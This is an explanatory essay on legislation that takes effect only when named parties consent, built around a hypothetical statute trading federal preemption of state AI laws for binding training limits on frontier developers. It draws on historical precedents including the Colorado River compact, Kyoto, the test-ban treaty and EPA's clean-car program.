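# AI governance rules that take effect only when major developers accept limits

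## What it means for a law to wait for consent

Conditional entry into force means that a legislature enacts a rule now, but the rule becomes binding only once a stated condition is met. The condition can be almost anything, including the agreement of named or defined parties to constraints on themselves. Many treaties work this way, as did an American clean-car program of the 1990s that took effect only after carmakers signed up. In the AI version, Congress would write a rule that takes effect only when the companies training the most capable models accept binding limits. In return, Congress would give those companies something they want, usually relief from state law.

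### Three dates

Every statute has three dates, though they are often too close together to need distinguishing. Enactment is the day the text becomes law, which in the United States is usually the day a president or governor signs it. Entry into force is the day the text begins to have legal effect. Application is the day a particular duty begins to bind a particular party, and it can differ from one company to the next.

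Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but many of its substantive duties begin only in 2028, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Whistleblower protections start on the earlier date, and large developers' duties on safety frameworks and audits begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Smaller companies may have a later date. A summary from before the signing, *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*, says the audit duty starts on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after a company meets the law's revenue threshold.

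A law with a conditional start has a trigger instead of a fixed effective date. The trigger is the clause stating the condition that starts the rule, and until that condition is met, the law is enacted but has no effect on anyone. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes two examples. In 2013 and 2014, Connecticut and Maine passed labeling requirements for genetically modified food that would take effect only if enough other states passed similar ones. Vermont then enacted a labeling law that did go into effect. Less than a month later, President Obama signed a federal statute barring state labels of this kind, so the Connecticut and Maine requirements could no longer take effect.

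Any law can be repealed or replaced before it takes effect. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 had an ordinary start date, which legislators pushed back to June 30, 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement on May 14, 2026. When a law's start depends on a condition, the wait can last indefinitely, which gives opponents longer to repeal it.

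### Preemption, and why AI developers want it

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." Congress can preempt state law expressly, by saying so in a statute, or by implication, where courts find the intent in a statute's structure and purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) is the standard short guide to both. Congress can also choose between a ceiling, which forbids states to go beyond the federal rule, and a floor, which displaces weaker state rules but leaves more protective ones in force. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law organization, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since states may set stricter pollution standards than the federal one but not weaker ones.

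Congress rarely displaces state law without putting something in its place. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that, under Supreme Court rulings, Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private actors in it. A statute that trades preemption for limits on developers therefore needs those limits both as the developers' side of the trade and as the federal regulation that preemption requires. It is less clear whether limits that bind only the companies that signed up would be enough.

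Three states already regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois then added a requirement for annual independent audits. Illinois lawmakers put the three states' share of the US AI market at roughly 40 percent (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Developers' main complaint is that later states may pass different laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), praised the three laws for resembling one another, warned against a "patchwork" if later states depart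 from them, and asked for a national framework. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, made the same case at a December 2026 panel (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the panel that states had stepped in because Congress had not. Developers want a single national rule, and only Congress can give them one that states cannot undo, so Congress can ask for something in return.

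### A statute that waits for five developers

Suppose Congress passes a statute that displaces state AI safety laws only after five named developers accept an enforceable limit on training. No such statute exists, but the example has seven parts, and any real law that takes effect conditionally would have to specify each of them.

| Part | In the invented statute |
|---|---|
| Who must accept | Five companies, listed by name |
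| What they accept | An agreement with the Secretary of Commerce not to train a model above a stated amount of computation without federal approval |
| Participation threshold | All five |
| Who certifies | The Secretary, by a published finding within 30 days of the fifth signature |
| Deadline | Two years after enactment |
| Fallback rule | State AI safety laws stay in force |
| Off-ramp | A company may withdraw if a developer outside the agreement trains above the limit |

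Listing companies by name makes it easy to tell who has to sign, but the list goes out of date. A sixth company could reach the frontier a month after enactment, owe nothing under the agreement, and still benefit when state law stops applying. The statute could instead define a class of developers, as Illinois does, in line with California and New York. According to American Legal Blogger's summary, the Illinois text defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computational operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has annual gross revenue over $500 million. A class includes newcomers automatically, but if every member must accept, a company that joins the class just before the fifth signature can leave the condition unmet.

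The terms companies sign matter as much as which companies sign them. Acceptance is binding if a court or regulator can enforce it against the party that gave it. Much of what AI companies have agreed to so far would not qualify. Twenty of them signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* ranks among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compares. A White House order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement for showing models to the government before release. Under the invented statute, the Secretary can take a company to federal court for breaking its agreement.

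The participation threshold is the number of parties, or the share of an activity, that must accept a rule before it takes effect. Congress could require signatures from all five developers, from any four of them, or from developers responsible for 90 percent of the computation used in frontier training. The threshold determines whether a holdout, meaning a party that refuses to accept, can block the rule or free-ride on those who accept. If all five must sign, one refusal keeps state law in force for everyone. If only four must sign, the fifth company can refuse and escape both state law and the training limit, since the statute displaces state law for every company. Congress could deny this relief to a company that refused, but each company's relief would then depend partly on its own signature, and the statute would start to resemble an ordinary opt-in.

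An official also has to declare that the condition has been met. This published determination, called an in-effect finding, gives everyone the same start date. Suppose Illinois sues a developer for skipping its annual audit, and the developer replies that federal law has displaced the audit requirement. Without a finding, the judge would have to decide whether all five agreements are valid, and a judge in California might decide differently. If the statute says the Secretary *must* publish the finding once five valid signatures arrive, the Secretary only records that the condition has been met, but if it says the Secretary *may* publish when the result seems desirable, the law effectively needs a sixth party's consent.

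The fallback rule is the law that applies if the condition is never met, and the deadline sets when that law becomes permanent. Without a deadline, a company could keep the offer open for years while it watched what the states did.

I think the invented statute is most likely to fail because of its fallback, which leaves a developer that refuses the limits subject to state laws. Those laws are modest so far. CSIS describes the California and New York acts as requiring developers to disclose basic due diligence. OpenAI has publicly supported both of them and the Illinois act, according to Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. A company that can tolerate those duties has little reason to accept a cap on training to escape them. It might still sign if it expected much harsher state laws later, or if it wanted its rivals bound by the same cap.

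The hypothetical statute displaces state AI safety laws, even those stricter than the federal rule. Floor preemption, which would displace only the weaker ones, would make the offer even less attractive to developers. A developer could accept the training limit and then find that the Illinois audit requirement still applied because it was judged "more protective." According to Broadband Breakfast, it is an open question who would make that judgment under a House bill now being revised.

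An off-ramp is a provision that lets a party leave an agreement after it starts if stated events occur. Because companies can leave, signing is less risky, which should attract cautious ones, but the resulting limit is less dependable. The drafters also have to specify what happens after a company leaves, because the other four need to know whether their agreements still hold, and the states need to know whether their laws are in force again.

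Because the five parties are companies, private decisions would determine whether a public law takes effect. US constitutional law restricts private delegation, which means giving governmental power to private entities, and opponents of the statute would probably argue that it violates this restriction.

### Arrangements that look similar

Several other legal devices also make a rule depend on a condition, and people discussing AI policy sometimes treat them all as the same thing. They differ from the hypothetical five-developer statute in whose act changes the law and what the law is if nobody acts. Under that statute, five companies must act together to change the law, and if they do nothing, state law stays in force.

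The most similar arrangement is the safe harbor, a legal protection that each company can choose for itself. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed one in which AI companies that opted in would give the federal government access to their models and get relief from state AI laws, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for Federal Government to Preempt State AI Laws* reported. Such an offer has no participation threshold, so one company can get relief while a competitor stays under state law indefinitely, and neither can block the other.

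Congress could also reverse the default by banning all training above the limit from 2029 unless the five developers have signed an agreement by then. Delay would then hurt the companies by triggering the ban, whereas under the five-developer statute they lose only the relief. Congress tried something similar with the states in 1985. Any state that failed to arrange for disposal of its low-level radioactive waste by a set date would have to take ownership of the waste if the producer asked, and pay for damage if it was slow to do so. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down that requirement in *New York v. United States* (1992) because Congress may not force states to govern on its behalf. That reasoning doesn't protect companies, since Congress can regulate private business directly.

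Some legal duties begin when a model reaches a certain capability. For instance, a law could require an outside audit of any model that can break into computer networks unaided. Lehane asked Congress in September 2026 for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules of this general type. A company can avoid such a duty by not building the model, but once the model exists, the duty applies whether or not the company consents.

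A sunset clause automatically repeals a section or a whole statute (Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, 2022), in the simplest case on a set date. A House draft of June 2026 would have displaced state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That kind of time limit doesn't depend on anyone's consent. Congress could combine a sunset clause with a consent condition, so that preemption starts when the fifth developer signs and ends three years later.

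The last lookalike, "conditional preemption," causes the most confusion because of its name. American constitutional lawyers have used the term since the 1980s for a choice Congress gives *states* between regulating to a federal standard and having federal regulation displace their own. The classic case is the surface mining act of 1977. Rotunda (1984) explains in *The Doctrine of Conditional Preemption and Other Limitations on Tenth Amendment Restrictions* that each state could submit its own program for controlling coal mines within a fixed period. If a state submitted none, or failed to enforce the one it had, the Secretary of the Interior had to run a federal program there. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the act in 1981.

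A year later, in *FERC v. Mississippi*, the justices split five to four over a law that made state utility commissions consider federal energy standards. The majority treated the requirement as a condition on "continued state activity in an otherwise pre-emptible field," as the U.S. Supreme Court's official summary puts it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected that such conditions coerce states and leave voters unsure which government to blame. Rotunda thought her objection overlooked a restraint on Congress, which can threaten to take over a field only if it is willing to pay for regulating it when states decline. O'Connor's own 1992 opinion on radioactive waste still accepts that where Congress could regulate private activity directly, it may let states choose between regulating to federal standards and having federal law preempt theirs.

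Under the mining act, the states choose, and a state that does nothing loses control of the field to the federal government. The five-developer statute gives the choice to the companies instead, and every state keeps its own law if they do nothing. Rotunda's restraint also doesn't apply to this statute, because if the companies refuse, Congress has no program to run or pay for.

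## Statutes and treaties that waited for governments

In 1928 Congress passed a law with nearly all the features of the hypothetical five-developer statute, except that the parties were states instead of companies. The Boulder Canyon Project Act authorized the dam now called Hoover Dam and offered California water, power and flood control, but it had no effect until enough states had accepted a division of the Colorado River's water. Because one state refused, California also had to accept a permanent cap on its own use.

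### The Colorado River bargain

Most western states allocate water by prior appropriation, a rule under which whoever first puts water to use keeps the right to it. In the 1920s this rule alarmed California's neighbors. A federal dam would make far more of the river usable, California was growing fastest, and in 1922 the Supreme Court held that the rule could apply between states. That November, commissioners from the seven states of the river basin signed the Colorado River Compact. They could not agree on a share for each state, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. California* (1963), so they adopted a compromise proposed by Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce. It split the river between an upper and a lower basin and gave each 7.5 million acre-feet a year. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.)

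The Colorado River Compact was not binding until all seven state legislatures had approved it, under Article XI, and Arizona refused. Arizona objected that the division of water included Arizona's tributaries, especially the Gila River, and that those tributaries might have to supply part of any water owed to Mexico. The compact also left California free to claim most of the lower basin's share.

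Congress responded with its own trigger in Section 4(a) of *An Act To provide for the construction of works* (1928), which allowed the law to take effect in two ways. If all seven states ratified the compact, the president would proclaim it and the law would take effect with no cap on California. If the seven had not ratified within six months, six states were enough, provided that California was among them and all six waived the unanimity rule. In that case, California's legislature also had to promise "irrevocably and unconditionally" to use no more than 4.4 million acre-feet a year of the lower basin's water, plus at most half of any surplus.

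The cap therefore applied only if a signature was missing. The upper-basin states wanted the cap because they expected Arizona to stay out. If Arizona did, nobody would count its water use against the lower basin's 7.5 million acre-feet, and California could use that whole amount. The lower basin would then take more than the compact allowed, leaving less water upstream.

The figure of 4.4 million acre-feet was a compromise between 4.2 million and 4.6 million. When the seven governors met in Denver in 1927, Arizona proposed 300,000 acre-feet for Nevada and 3.6 million each for itself and California. California asked for about 4.6 million and rejected the upper basin governors' suggestion of 4.2 million. A Senate committee later wrote 4.6 million into the bill, and Senator Hayden of Arizona failed to cut it to 4.2 million. Senator Bratton of New Mexico then won a vote for the midpoint, which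 he had first suggested three days earlier.

California accepted because it had a lot to lose by waiting. The act authorized a reservoir of at least 20 million acre-feet, a power plant, and a canal to the Imperial Valley. Farmers there faced a constant threat of floods and got their water through a canal that ran partly through Mexico. Congress allowed the Treasury to advance up to $165 million. Until the trigger was met, officials could spend no money and begin no work under the act, and nobody could claim water connected with the dam. Section 6 also told the Federal Power Commission to license no power projects on the Colorado or its tributaries, except the Gila, until the act took effect. That ruled out the obvious way around the bargain, building a different dam under an ordinary federal license. A frontier developer that refused the imaginary training cap would face no comparable pressure,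 since it could carry on under state laws that at least one large developer already supports.

California's legislature moved quickly. Its *California Limitation Act* (1929), which the governor approved on March 4, repeated the promise in almost the words that Congress had prescribed. The promise applied only if the seven-state route failed, and only from the date of the president's proclamation, so California could not be bound by the cap without also getting the act that authorized the dam. Companies asked to sign a training limit in return for preemption would probably want the same protection, and Congress could provide it by having every agreement take effect on the day of the in-effect finding.

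On June 25, 1929, four days after the six months ran out, Hoover (1929), by then president, declared in *Proclamation 1882* that the seven states had not all ratified, that six of them had ratified and waived unanimity, that California had met its requirements, and that the act was effective that day. The published text of California's statute gives August 14, 1929, as its effective date, seven weeks after the proclamation. If each court had to decide for itself whether the conditions had been met, instead of relying on the president's finding, a mismatch like that could invite a lawsuit over whether the federal act had taken effect.

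Section 4(a) gave the president no deadline for issuing the proclamation and set no end date for the six-state route, so the offer could have stayed open for years. California's promise was permanent, and the act gave the state no way to withdraw if another state broke the compact.

### What Arizona gained by refusing

Arizona could not block the dam once Congress had lowered the ratification threshold from seven states to six, but it gained an advantage by refusing to ratify. California had promised the cap expressly "for the benefit of" six other states, including Arizona, even though Arizona had accepted nothing. Had Arizona ratified in time, the law would have taken effect by the seven-state route and the cap would never have come into force. *War for the Colorado River*, an account sympathetic to California, argues that Arizona should not be able to claim rights both as a party to the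 compact and under a promise that existed only because Arizona had stayed out.

Drafters of a backup route can easily overlook this form of free-riding. Congress added the cap to reassure the upper basin in case Arizona refused, but the cap also made refusal more attractive to Arizona. An AI statute could repeat the mistake if it took effect with four signatures when a fifth developer refused, but then held the four to a stricter training limit to make up for the missing signature. The fifth developer would escape the limit and face slower competitors.

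Congress did keep some leverage over Arizona. Under section 5 of the 1928 act, nobody could use water stored behind the dam without a contract from the secretary of the interior. Arizona finally ratified the compact in 1944 and contracted for 2.8 million acre-feet a year that same year, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation and Arizona*. The Arizona Legislature's *Ratification of Lake Mead contract* reproduces the contract, dated February 9, 1944. A holdout that still needs something from the government after a statute takes effect has a reason to join later, so a statute that grants all its benefits on the first day gives up that leverage.

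The states kept arguing about what California had promised, and Arizona sued in 1952. A court-appointed special master heard 340 witnesses over two years, and the justices decided the case in 1963, 34 years after the proclamation. Much of the dispute was about a cross-reference. Section 4(a) limited California to a share of the water apportioned by one paragraph of the compact, and the compact defined the river system to include its tributaries. California argued that its 4.4 million acre-feet therefore came out of a total that included Arizona's tributaries. Because the tributaries held 2 million acre-feet, California's reading would have given it about a million more than Arizona's reading.

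The U.S. Supreme Court rejected California's argument, relying heavily on the Senate debates, in which senators had bargained only over the main river. The majority also held that Congress had itself divided the lower basin's water, with 4.4 million acre-feet for California, 2.8 million for Arizona and 300,000 for Nevada, although section 4(a) had only invited the three states to agree on such a division and they never did. The secretary had already signed contracts with California users for 5,362,000 acre-feet, so 962,000 of that could come only from surplus. The dissenters thought section 4(a) was only a condition for the act to take effect. On their reading, it set a ceiling on California and gave no water to anyone.

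The parties to this lawsuit agreed that the act had taken effect, but they disputed what the accepted limit covered. For AI, a similar dispute would be about how to count computation. If five companies agree to a limit on training, a court may have to decide whether it includes the computation used to generate training data or to fine-tune a model after its main training run. If the law borrows its definition from another document, as the 1928 act did, that question would be left to the court.

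### Connecticut's labels

In 2013, Connecticut became the first state to enact a general labeling requirement for genetically engineered food, but the requirement has never applied to any product. Section 3 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Genetically-Engineered Food* (2013) had an effective date of October 1, 2013, but its labeling duty would begin only on the first October 1 after the state's commissioner of consumer protection recognized two events. First, four other states, including one bordering Connecticut, had to enact consistent labeling laws. Second, the northeastern states with such laws had to have a combined population above 20 million.

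The population condition was more demanding than it looks, because it came close to giving New York and Pennsylvania a joint veto. The official bill summary, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Genetically Engineered Food* (2013), lists the 2010 population of all eight states that counted toward it. The other six states total 19.66 million people, too few to meet the condition, so New York or Pennsylvania had to act. New York could meet it with any one of the other states, since even New York and Vermont together have 20,003,843 people. Without New York, Pennsylvania would have needed New Jersey, or else Massachusetts and at least one more state.

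Sources give different reasons for the trigger. The Connecticut Governor's Office's *Law Gives Consumers the Right to Know What's in Their Food* (2013) presents the statute as a way of "catalyzing other states to take similar action." Coatney (2013), writing for a site on biotechnology and farming, cites another explanation from the same office, that the condition would protect local farming. The International Business Times' *‘Army of Lobbyists’ Led By Monsanto Helped Neuter GMO Labeling Law* presents the clause as a victory for the seed company Monsanto and a biotechnology trade association, whose lobbyists had pressed lawmakers to add it. These accounts are compatible, because a legislator who wanted labels but feared isolating the state's farmers could vote for the clause, and so could one who expected its condition never to be met.

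Other states had little reason to help Connecticut. A state that ratified under the Colorado River statute came closer to getting a dam or a secure share of the river. A state that passed a labeling law got nothing from Connecticut in return and faced a political fight with the food industry. By 2016 Maine and Vermont had enacted laws, but neither state borders Connecticut, and together they had under 2 million people. Maine's law was also dormant, as Nutritional Outlook's *Connecticut and Maine's GMO-labeling bills are dormant until other states join in* reported. Two dormant statutes that each count only laws already in force can keep each other waiting forever, but Connecticut's drafters at least avoided this problem by counting laws that other states had enacted, whether or not they were in force.

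Vermont's law had a fixed start date and took effect on July 1, 2016. Within two weeks Congress had passed the federal override. Under the U.S. Congress' *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016), no state may establish or "continue in effect" a requirement to label food or seed as genetically engineered. This preemption took effect immediately, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 114-403*. The Department of Agriculture, however, had two years to write the federal disclosure rules that would replace the state ones. Food companies were therefore freed from state law before they had to comply with the federal rules, which were also easier to meet. Connecticut would have required the words "Produced with Genetic Engineering" on the package, while the federal act let manufacturers choose between text, a symbol and an electronic link.

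This is a warning to any legislature that hopes to pressure an industry with a dormant law. Connecticut's clause set no deadline, so the companies lost nothing while the law was dormant, and they had three years to seek a federal override. Vermont's law set a date by which they had to change their packaging. The timing suggests that this deadline did more to prompt Congress to act than the two dormant laws did, although the food industry had already been asking for a uniform national rule.

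Connecticut's labeling requirement for genetically engineered food is still in its statutes, and in 2014 legislators made a second rule depend on the same trigger. Under the current *Connecticut Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, the definition of "natural food" excludes genetically engineered food only once the commissioner recognizes the events that were supposed to trigger the labeling requirement. A fixed expiry date would have removed both provisions without another vote.

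### Kyoto and the power of the last large emitter

Treaty negotiators can write a participation threshold as a number of countries, a share of some activity, or a list of names. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for industrialized countries, combined a number with a share. Under Article 25, it would enter into force 90 days after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialized countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The conference that adopted the protocol attached a table of the 1990 figures, which fixed each country's share in advance.

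The United States had 36.1 percent of those emissions, Russia 17.4 percent and Japan 8.5 percent. Blocking the treaty took more than 45 percent, so no single country could do it while the others seemed likely to join. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, Russia could block it by also staying out.

| Who stays out | Share of 1990 emissions still available | Can the treaty start? |
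|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | Yes |
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | Just over 55% | Yes, barely |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

With the United States out, the remaining countries could lose no more than 8.9 percentage points. Russia had almost twice that, so it could stop the treaty alone. Japan fell just short of a veto, but it would have had one if Australia, with about 2 percent, had also stayed out. Australia announced in June 2002 that it would not ratify, just after Japan ratified.

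Russia used its position as leverage, although its target already let it emit as much as in 1990 and its industry had shrunk sharply since then. In May 2004 the European Union settled terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would move faster toward ratification. Russia's ratification that November raised the ratifying countries' share from 44.2 to 61.6 percent. The protocol entered into force on February 16, 2005, more than seven years after its adoption and without the largest emitter.

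Kyoto's share threshold allowed the treaty to survive the loss of its most important member, but that loss gave the next-largest member much more power. The same could happen with a rule that takes effect when developers with 90 percent of frontier training computation have signed. Any company with more than 10 percent could block it. If a company with 8 percent refused to sign, any other company with more than 2 percent could block it too. Kyoto's drafters fixed the shares by using a past year, but shares of AI computation change quickly, so a statute would have to name a measurement date or let the set of companies able to block it change during negotiations.

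### The test ban and its 44 names

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force. Article XIV requires all 44 states named in an annex to ratify it first. Negotiators chose states that had taken part in the 1996 disarmament conference and had nuclear power or research reactors, because a ban seemed of little use without the countries able to build a bomb.

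More than 170 states have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it cannot take effect until nine specific states also ratify it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, and the U.S. Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, becoming the ninth. During the negotiations, India objected to a clause that made the treaty depend on its consent even though it had already said it would not join.

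The countries that ratified the treaty cannot easily fix this, because its amendment procedure becomes available only after entry into force. Article XIV provides for conferences on speeding up ratification, but participants can only encourage the missing states to join. Congress rescued the Colorado River compact, which required unanimity, by approving a six-state version and offering a dam to the states that accepted it, but no body has comparable authority over the 44 states. If an AI statute set its threshold too high, Congress could use its authority over developers to lower it, though it would have to pass a second statute.

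The test ban treaty has been useful even though it is not in force. Its signatories pay for a worldwide network of stations that detects explosions, and from the treaty's opening for signature until 2017, only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced nuclear tests. But a state gives up very little by leaving a treaty that is not yet in force. Russia could withdraw its ratification by passing a domestic law, without the notice that the treaty would require from a member once in force.

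### AI treaties, and how members leave

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, so no particular country can block it. The convention mainly obliges governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI. It does not limit AI training, so it can be useful even if only a few countries adopt it.

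Proposals to restrict training itself depend much more on who takes part. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement that would limit the scale of training and stop some kinds of research. They built it around a coalition led by the United States and China, and proposed to check compliance by tracking AI chips. Those two countries would each have something close to a veto, whether or not a clause named them, because five small countries could not make such an agreement work. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for the plan does not yet exist.

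Treaties' rules on leaving vary as much as their rules on taking effect. A Kyoto member had to stay for three years and then give a year's notice, as Canada did when it left in December 2012. A member of the test-ban treaty could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The Council of Europe's convention requires about three months' notice. For a limit on AI training, the notice period should depend on how quickly the departing party could act. A government or company that already had the chips could begin a prohibited training run on the day its notice expired, so the others would need enough time to detect its preparations and decide whether to leave too.

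## The American clean-car rule that waited for carmakers

In December 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finished the National Low Emission Vehicle program, a regulation to cut pollution from new cars. The program could start only if 23 named carmakers accepted it, and they wanted commitments from the northeastern states first. All 23 signed, nine northeastern governments joined them, and the program took effect on March 2, 1998. It resembles the five-developer statute more closely than the Colorado River act or the treaties do, because private companies had to accept limits and got relief from state law in return.

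### Why EPA needed consent

New cars in the United States must meet either the federal emission standards or California's. In 1967, Congress barred states from setting their own standards but exempted California, according to the National Academies. Under section 177 of the Clean Air Act, any other state may copy California's standards exactly if it gives carmakers two years' notice.

In the early 1990s California's car standards were much stricter than the federal ones, and several northeastern states wanted to adopt them to reduce ozone, the main harmful ingredient of smog. Ozone drifts between states, so a state can exceed the federal ozone limit no matter how strictly it regulates its own sources. Pollution from Baltimore adds to Philadelphia's, and Philadelphia's adds to New York's. In 1990 Congress grouped 12 states and the District of Columbia into an ozone region and let their governors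 propose joint measures by majority vote. In February 1994 the governors' commission asked EPA to make the whole region adopt California's standards, though Virginia, Delaware, New Jersey and New Hampshire voted against the request. EPA agreed that December.

EPA could not tighten the federal standards instead, because the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act also barred it from mandating new exhaust standards for any model year before 2004. Senators had disagreed about whether a second round of stricter standards would be necessary, and they compromised by telling EPA to study the question first.

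Virginia and the carmakers' trade associations sued over the order to the states, and a federal appeals court struck it down in March 1997. EPA had argued that the states had a choice, because a state could submit a substitute plan. Judge Randolph (1997) noted in *Virginia v. EPA* that California's program would cut a state's emissions of nitrogen oxides by 4 percent and of volatile organic compounds by 2 percent, while a substitute had to cut them by 14.1 and 13 percent, using measures that EPA had already judged impracticable. The court therefore treated the order as compulsory. It held that sections 177 and 202 of the act barred EPA from forcing states to adopt California's program, though states may choose to do so. The judges did not need to decide Virginia's constitutional objections.

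Five weeks after the ruling in the carmakers' favor, their associations wrote to EPA that they still wanted the voluntary program. The states' commission did the same, according to EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (1997), which set out the program's framework. The ruling had removed the order, but each state could still adopt California's standards on its own. Six northeastern states had already done so, and Maine had nearly finished. Carmakers might have to design and test one fleet for California's standards and another for the federal ones, and the boundary between the two markets would shift whenever a legislature switched standards. Under the voluntary program, they could sell most models nationwide.

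The states also had a reason to want a national program. People who move bring their cars with them, so a state with California's standards still gets dirtier cars from elsewhere.

### How the parties signed up

The two sides negotiated for years but never signed a common agreement. Each initialed its own memorandum, and the two texts differed on how much the states would promise. For example, the carmakers wanted certain states to agree not to adopt California's standards even as a backup, and the states refused. EPA decided that further talks would not settle the remaining issues, so it wrote a complete set of terms and asked each party to accept or refuse them as a whole. EPA's final rule, *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (1998), set a short timetable.

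| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 16, 1997 | EPA signs the final rule |
| January 30, 1998 | States' acceptances due |
| February 17, 1998 | Carmakers' acceptances due |
| March 2, 1998 | EPA's in-effect finding due |
| March 1999 | Most states' binding regulations due (September 1999 for Delaware, New Hampshire, Virginia and the District of Columbia) |

EPA was in a hurry partly because it wanted cleaner cars on sale for model year 1999. It also expected some parties to hesitate until they knew who else would join, and warned that a late acceptance could jeopardize that schedule. The states went first, so the carmakers could see which states had joined, and what wording they had used, before deciding.

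To accept, each state's governor sent an executive order or letter, and the head of the state's environmental agency followed with a letter giving the details. The state promised that until model year 2006 carmakers could comply with the national program instead of any California-style program it had adopted. States that already required carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles, in practice electric cars, could keep that requirement, while the other states declared that they did not intend to adopt one.

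In these letters, the states acknowledged that their promises did not yet have the force of law. The carmakers objected to that language, but several states told EPA that they could not commit without it until they had completed formal rulemaking. EPA sided with the states and relied on the second step to bind them, which required each state to put its promise into regulations and add them to its federally approved air-quality plan within a year or 18 months.

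To join the program, a carmaker needed only to submit a notice signed by its vice president for environmental affairs or an official of at least equal authority. Both carmakers and states had to declare their support for the program's legitimacy and for EPA's authority to create it. A party that later wanted to challenge the program in court would have had to explain why it had made that declaration.

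EPA prescribed the wording of the acceptances. There was no common contract, so this was the only way to ensure that everyone had agreed to the same terms. It also made the in-effect finding a clerical check. If EPA had needed to judge whether a differently worded promise was good enough, it might have had to hold another round of public comment, and the program could have missed its first model year. Drafters of the five-developer statute could do the same by printing the training agreement in the statute.

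### Acceptances that depended on one another

The trigger had a participation threshold for carmakers and none for states. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2003), EPA had to find the program in effect if four things were true:

- all 23 listed carmakers had validly accepted;
- every state that accepted had done so validly;
- the parties' permitted conditions had been met;
- no valid withdrawal had taken effect.

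Rolls-Royce therefore had the same veto as General Motors, while the program could in principle start without any particular state.

EPA let states and carmakers set further thresholds by attaching conditions to their acceptances. A state could require that all the listed carmakers join, and a carmaker could name the states and other carmakers it insisted on. Either could also make its acceptance conditional on EPA's finding. EPA allowed no other conditions. When the states asked to make their acceptances depend on a separate agreement with the carmakers about promoting advanced vehicles, EPA refused and told them to sign that agreement before the deadline if they wanted it.

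The carmakers had told EPA that they would join only if all 13 northeastern governments did. On January 30, EPA (1998) announced that nine favored the program: Virginia, the District of Columbia, Maryland, Delaware, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Connecticut, Rhode Island and New Hampshire. Maine, Massachusetts, New York and Vermont had declined.

DieselNet's *Carmakers to push on with the National LEV program* (1998) reported that General Motors, Ford and Chrysler said within five days that they would go ahead anyway. If EPA had written the carmakers' demand into the trigger, the four refusals would have stopped the program, and EPA would have had to amend the regulation to revive it. Instead, the demand was a condition that each carmaker could choose to attach, so the carmakers could drop it themselves. The negotiators of the test-ban treaty wrote the names of 44 countries into the text, so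 its members have not been able to drop that requirement in the same way.

The carmakers also had less freedom to refuse the national program than their earlier position implied. California had planned to make large carmakers sell a rising share of zero-emission vehicles, from 2 percent in 1998 to 10 percent from 2003, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking*. The state dropped the early stages in exchange for several promises, including one to build a cleaner car for the national market from 2001, according to the board's *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*. These companies would have to make much the same car whether or not New York joined, and the national program at least gave them relief from state rules.

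The final acceptances depended on one another. EPA's in-effect finding, *Control of Air Pollution from New Motor Vehicles*, records that several carmakers had accepted on condition that the nine states joined, that every other carmaker joined, or that EPA made its finding by March 2. Several states had also set conditions. These terms let a carmaker sign early without the risk of being bound when its competitors were not.

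Conditions like these can be circular. If two companies each make their acceptance count only once the other's does, then on a strict reading neither ever counts. The regulations dealt with one version of this problem by requiring EPA to disregard any condition that depended on EPA itself finding the program in effect. For the conditions that tied the parties to one another, EPA looked at all the notices together and concluded that every condition was satisfied. A statute could prevent disputes over this by providing that acceptances conditional on each other all count once the last one arrives.

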